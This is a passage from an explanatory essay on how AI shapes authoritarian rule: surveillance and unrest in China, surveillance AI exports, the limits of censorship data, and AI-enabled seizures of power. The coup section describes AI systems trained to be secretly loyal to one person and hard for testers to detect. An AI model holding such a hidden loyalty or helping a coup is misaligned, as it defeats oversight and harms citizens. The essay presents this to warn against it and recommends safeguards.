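Finding out whether the AI prevented later protests was harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make the AI seem to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police can't control. They had a statistical program search 18 kinds of weather data, such as rain, thunder and visibility, for conditions that made local unrest more likely when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest in places where police already had more AI. Their main estimate was roughly:

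effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI stock

The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of AI and 0.69, a quarter lower, in one with a stock one standard deviation above average. Where police had bought cameras as well as AI, the reduction was about half, but cameras alone didn't reduce the effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies didn't clearly reduce it either, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better-run local governments.

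The evidence is good but not conclusive. The main estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it passed when the researchers controlled for changes linked to population. Police forces that bought more AI may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't detect. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Calling less unrest a harm also relies on the moral judgment that people should be free to protest against their government.

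The purchases also improved the technology. In the two years after a company won its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of nearly half. Some were for ordinary businesses. Access to police data, such as video from street cameras, probably helped. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

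### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international export deals between 2008 and 2021. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
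| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much, but they are generally richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. After allowing for this, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were about 3 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from any given seller. For Chinese exports, the difference was about 22 points. Autocracies and weak democracies were also especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less free and fair around the same time. The AI may have contributed to this decline, or the same rulers may have decided both to buy the AI and to weaken elections.

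The figures come mainly from companies' announcements, so they miss secret sales. Only about 5% of the deals had a known price. The figures also don't show what buyers did with the equipment, which one city might use to find a lost child and another to identify protesters.

### The autocrat's information problem

An autocrat wants to stop opponents from organising, but Talgatova (2026) points out that managing threats from the public also requires information about its grievances and its support for him. Censorship makes people hide both. The political scientist Henry Farrell explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) that this is why some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read. Without such information, a small protest can turn into a revolution the ruler did not expect, as in Tunisia in 2010 and 2011.

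Repression can also leave a ruler with worse advisers. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin describe a vicious circle. Repression makes a dictator safer for now, but gives him more to lose if he loses power. He therefore values loyalty in his subordinates more than competence, which makes bad decisions more likely, and even subordinates who know better can't stop him.

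An AI adviser might break this circle, because it could be competent without being a rival for the dictator's job. That could save many lives. For example, an accurate forecast of how hard Ukrainians would fight might have persuaded Vladimir Putin not to invade. But it might instead have persuaded him to prepare the invasion better, or he might not have believed it.

The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a dictator who can't tell who opposes him has to keep the whole population fairly content. Suppose 1,000 of a province's million people would lead an uprising. If the ruler doesn't know who they are, he might spend 100 million on clinics and schools for everyone. If surveillance identifies them, he can spend 10 million on arresting them and cut the clinics, which leaves even people who never thought of rebelling worse off.

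Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance. He found that afterward they spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods.

So it matters which part of the information problem a tool solves. A famine forecast can help both a ruler and his people, while a list of protest organisers helps the ruler against his people. A developer could try to sell only the first kind of information, but a forecasting tool that answers any question would provide both.

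### Whether AI would tell an autocrat the truth

AI may give autocrats a false picture of their countries. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that machine learning can't make up for data that officials have falsified and frightened citizens have censored. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, local officials bypassed the system and punished a doctor who had raised the alarm. They kept reporting no new cases, so an AI that relied on their reports would have found nothing wrong.

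Machine learning can also reinforce a government's prejudices. If police train a model on past arrests, it will direct them to the groups they already suspect, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. This happens in democracies too, but people there can complain in public with some chance of success. Farrell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse where complaining is dangerous and the leader's ideology shapes what the model is used to find.

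Farrell has since described these arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang used a censorship model from a Chinese social media company to score 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. He found that self-censorship made such models much worse at recognising dissent, and that more data of the same kind barely helped. A government's AI can learn less from what people say as repression increases, which Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

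Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved the model considerably, but they don't solve the whole problem because people in China use puns and code words that rarely appear abroad. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) gives the example of the protesters of 2022 who held up blank sheets of paper, which censors hadn't prepared for. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, notes that human censors still make the final decision in doubtful cases, and that it is unclear whether AI has made repression cheaper overall.

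Regimes also have trouble using AI to find opponents because real threats are rare. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that is 99% accurate and a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime. Among a million people, the system would catch 99 of the 100 real threats but also flag 9,999 other people. Police could arrest everyone flagged and create new enemies, or raise the threshold for flagging people and miss more of the real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI can't remove this choice, and conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible.

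A government doesn't need perfect accuracy. If police ran a second check that was also 99% accurate, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, they would be left with 98 real opponents and about 100 innocent people. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because someone who looks suspicious in one check will often look suspicious in another. Still, combining several sources could make the list short enough to act on. A ruthless government might also accept many more false arrests than a democratic one would.

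Recognising a known face is much easier than predicting who will rebel, as Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge. It also doesn't depend on what people dare to say. This probably explains how facial recognition could reduce unrest in China even though censorship makes other data less reliable. Some uses don't need a prediction. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly stopped bank customers from travelling to a protest by turning the health codes on their phones red, as if they had been exposed to COVID-19.

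Today's forecasters have access to much better information than the models Farrell and colleagues wrote about. They can read foreign news and might compare official harvest reports with satellite images. But an autocrat still has to let them do this and accept the answer, which Mao would not do after July 1959. AI may therefore help autocrats find their opponents sooner than it helps them notice their own mistakes, which would be the worst combination for the people they rule.

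### Seizing power

The same advantages could help someone become an autocrat. Forethought argues that AI more capable than human experts could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The people most likely to do this would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, since they could gain exclusive access to the strongest systems. With millions of copies of an AI that is an expert strategist, they could plan, persuade and develop weapons far faster than anyone trying to stop them.

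Forethought also worries about the loyalty of AI systems that replace soldiers and officials. Every ruler now depends on people who can refuse an order. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6%. If obedient AI systems replaced 90 of them, that chance would rise to about 60%. Someone might also train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, which testers could find hard to detect.

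An AI forecaster or mediator couldn't carry out a coup by itself. The danger of a coup depends largely on governments giving AI control of weapons and administration. Forethought recommends that AI companies train their systems not to help with coups and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person commands too much of it. These precautions have to be in place beforehand, because a leader who is already close to seizing power could remove many of them.

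### Giving more people access

Forethought also wants AI companies to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. In its 2024 essay, it suggests that companies, governments and opposition parties may need powerful epistemic tools at about the same time, so that each can keep the others in check.

The hypothetical country shows why this could be worth doing even when the government is fairly good. Giving the tools only to the elected government did more good than giving them to everyone, but that result assumes the government's aims won't change when nobody else can match its abilities. If its alignment fell from +0.4 to below about +0.31, equal access would have been better. A government that no longer feared losing elections might easily change that much.

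Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, give the widest access. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best of them had been an average of four months behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own machines. That gap in ability was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap between open and closed models depends on which models one compares. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* put DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, about 5 months behind one group of comparable closed models and 8 to 9 months behind another. These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released, so people inside those companies may have a longer lead.

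With a gap of a few months, no company is likely to keep an advantage for long just by having a better public model. But running many copies of a model takes many chips, even if the model itself is free. If a civic group and a large government downloaded the same model on the same day, the government would still get far more work out of it because it could run more copies.

Open models also reach people who want to do harm, and nobody can take back the copies those people make. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each fix revealed the weakness it repaired. Wide access is most dangerous for tools that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because one malicious user may be enough.

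A company could let courts, journalists, opposition parties and relief agencies use its best forecaster without offering it as a free download. The company would run the forecaster on its own computers, where it could watch for misuse and close accounts. Fewer criminals would get access this way, but the company would have a lot of power, since it could read users' questions and decide whom to cut off. Using several competing providers would reduce that power. For forecasts about shared dangers such as epidemics, publishing the answers would be simpler.

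All these arrangements work best where people can act on what they learn. An opposition party that discovers a plan to cancel an election can go to court or call a protest if judges are independent and protest is legal. If its leaders are in prison and the police have the same tools, wide access will protect people much less.
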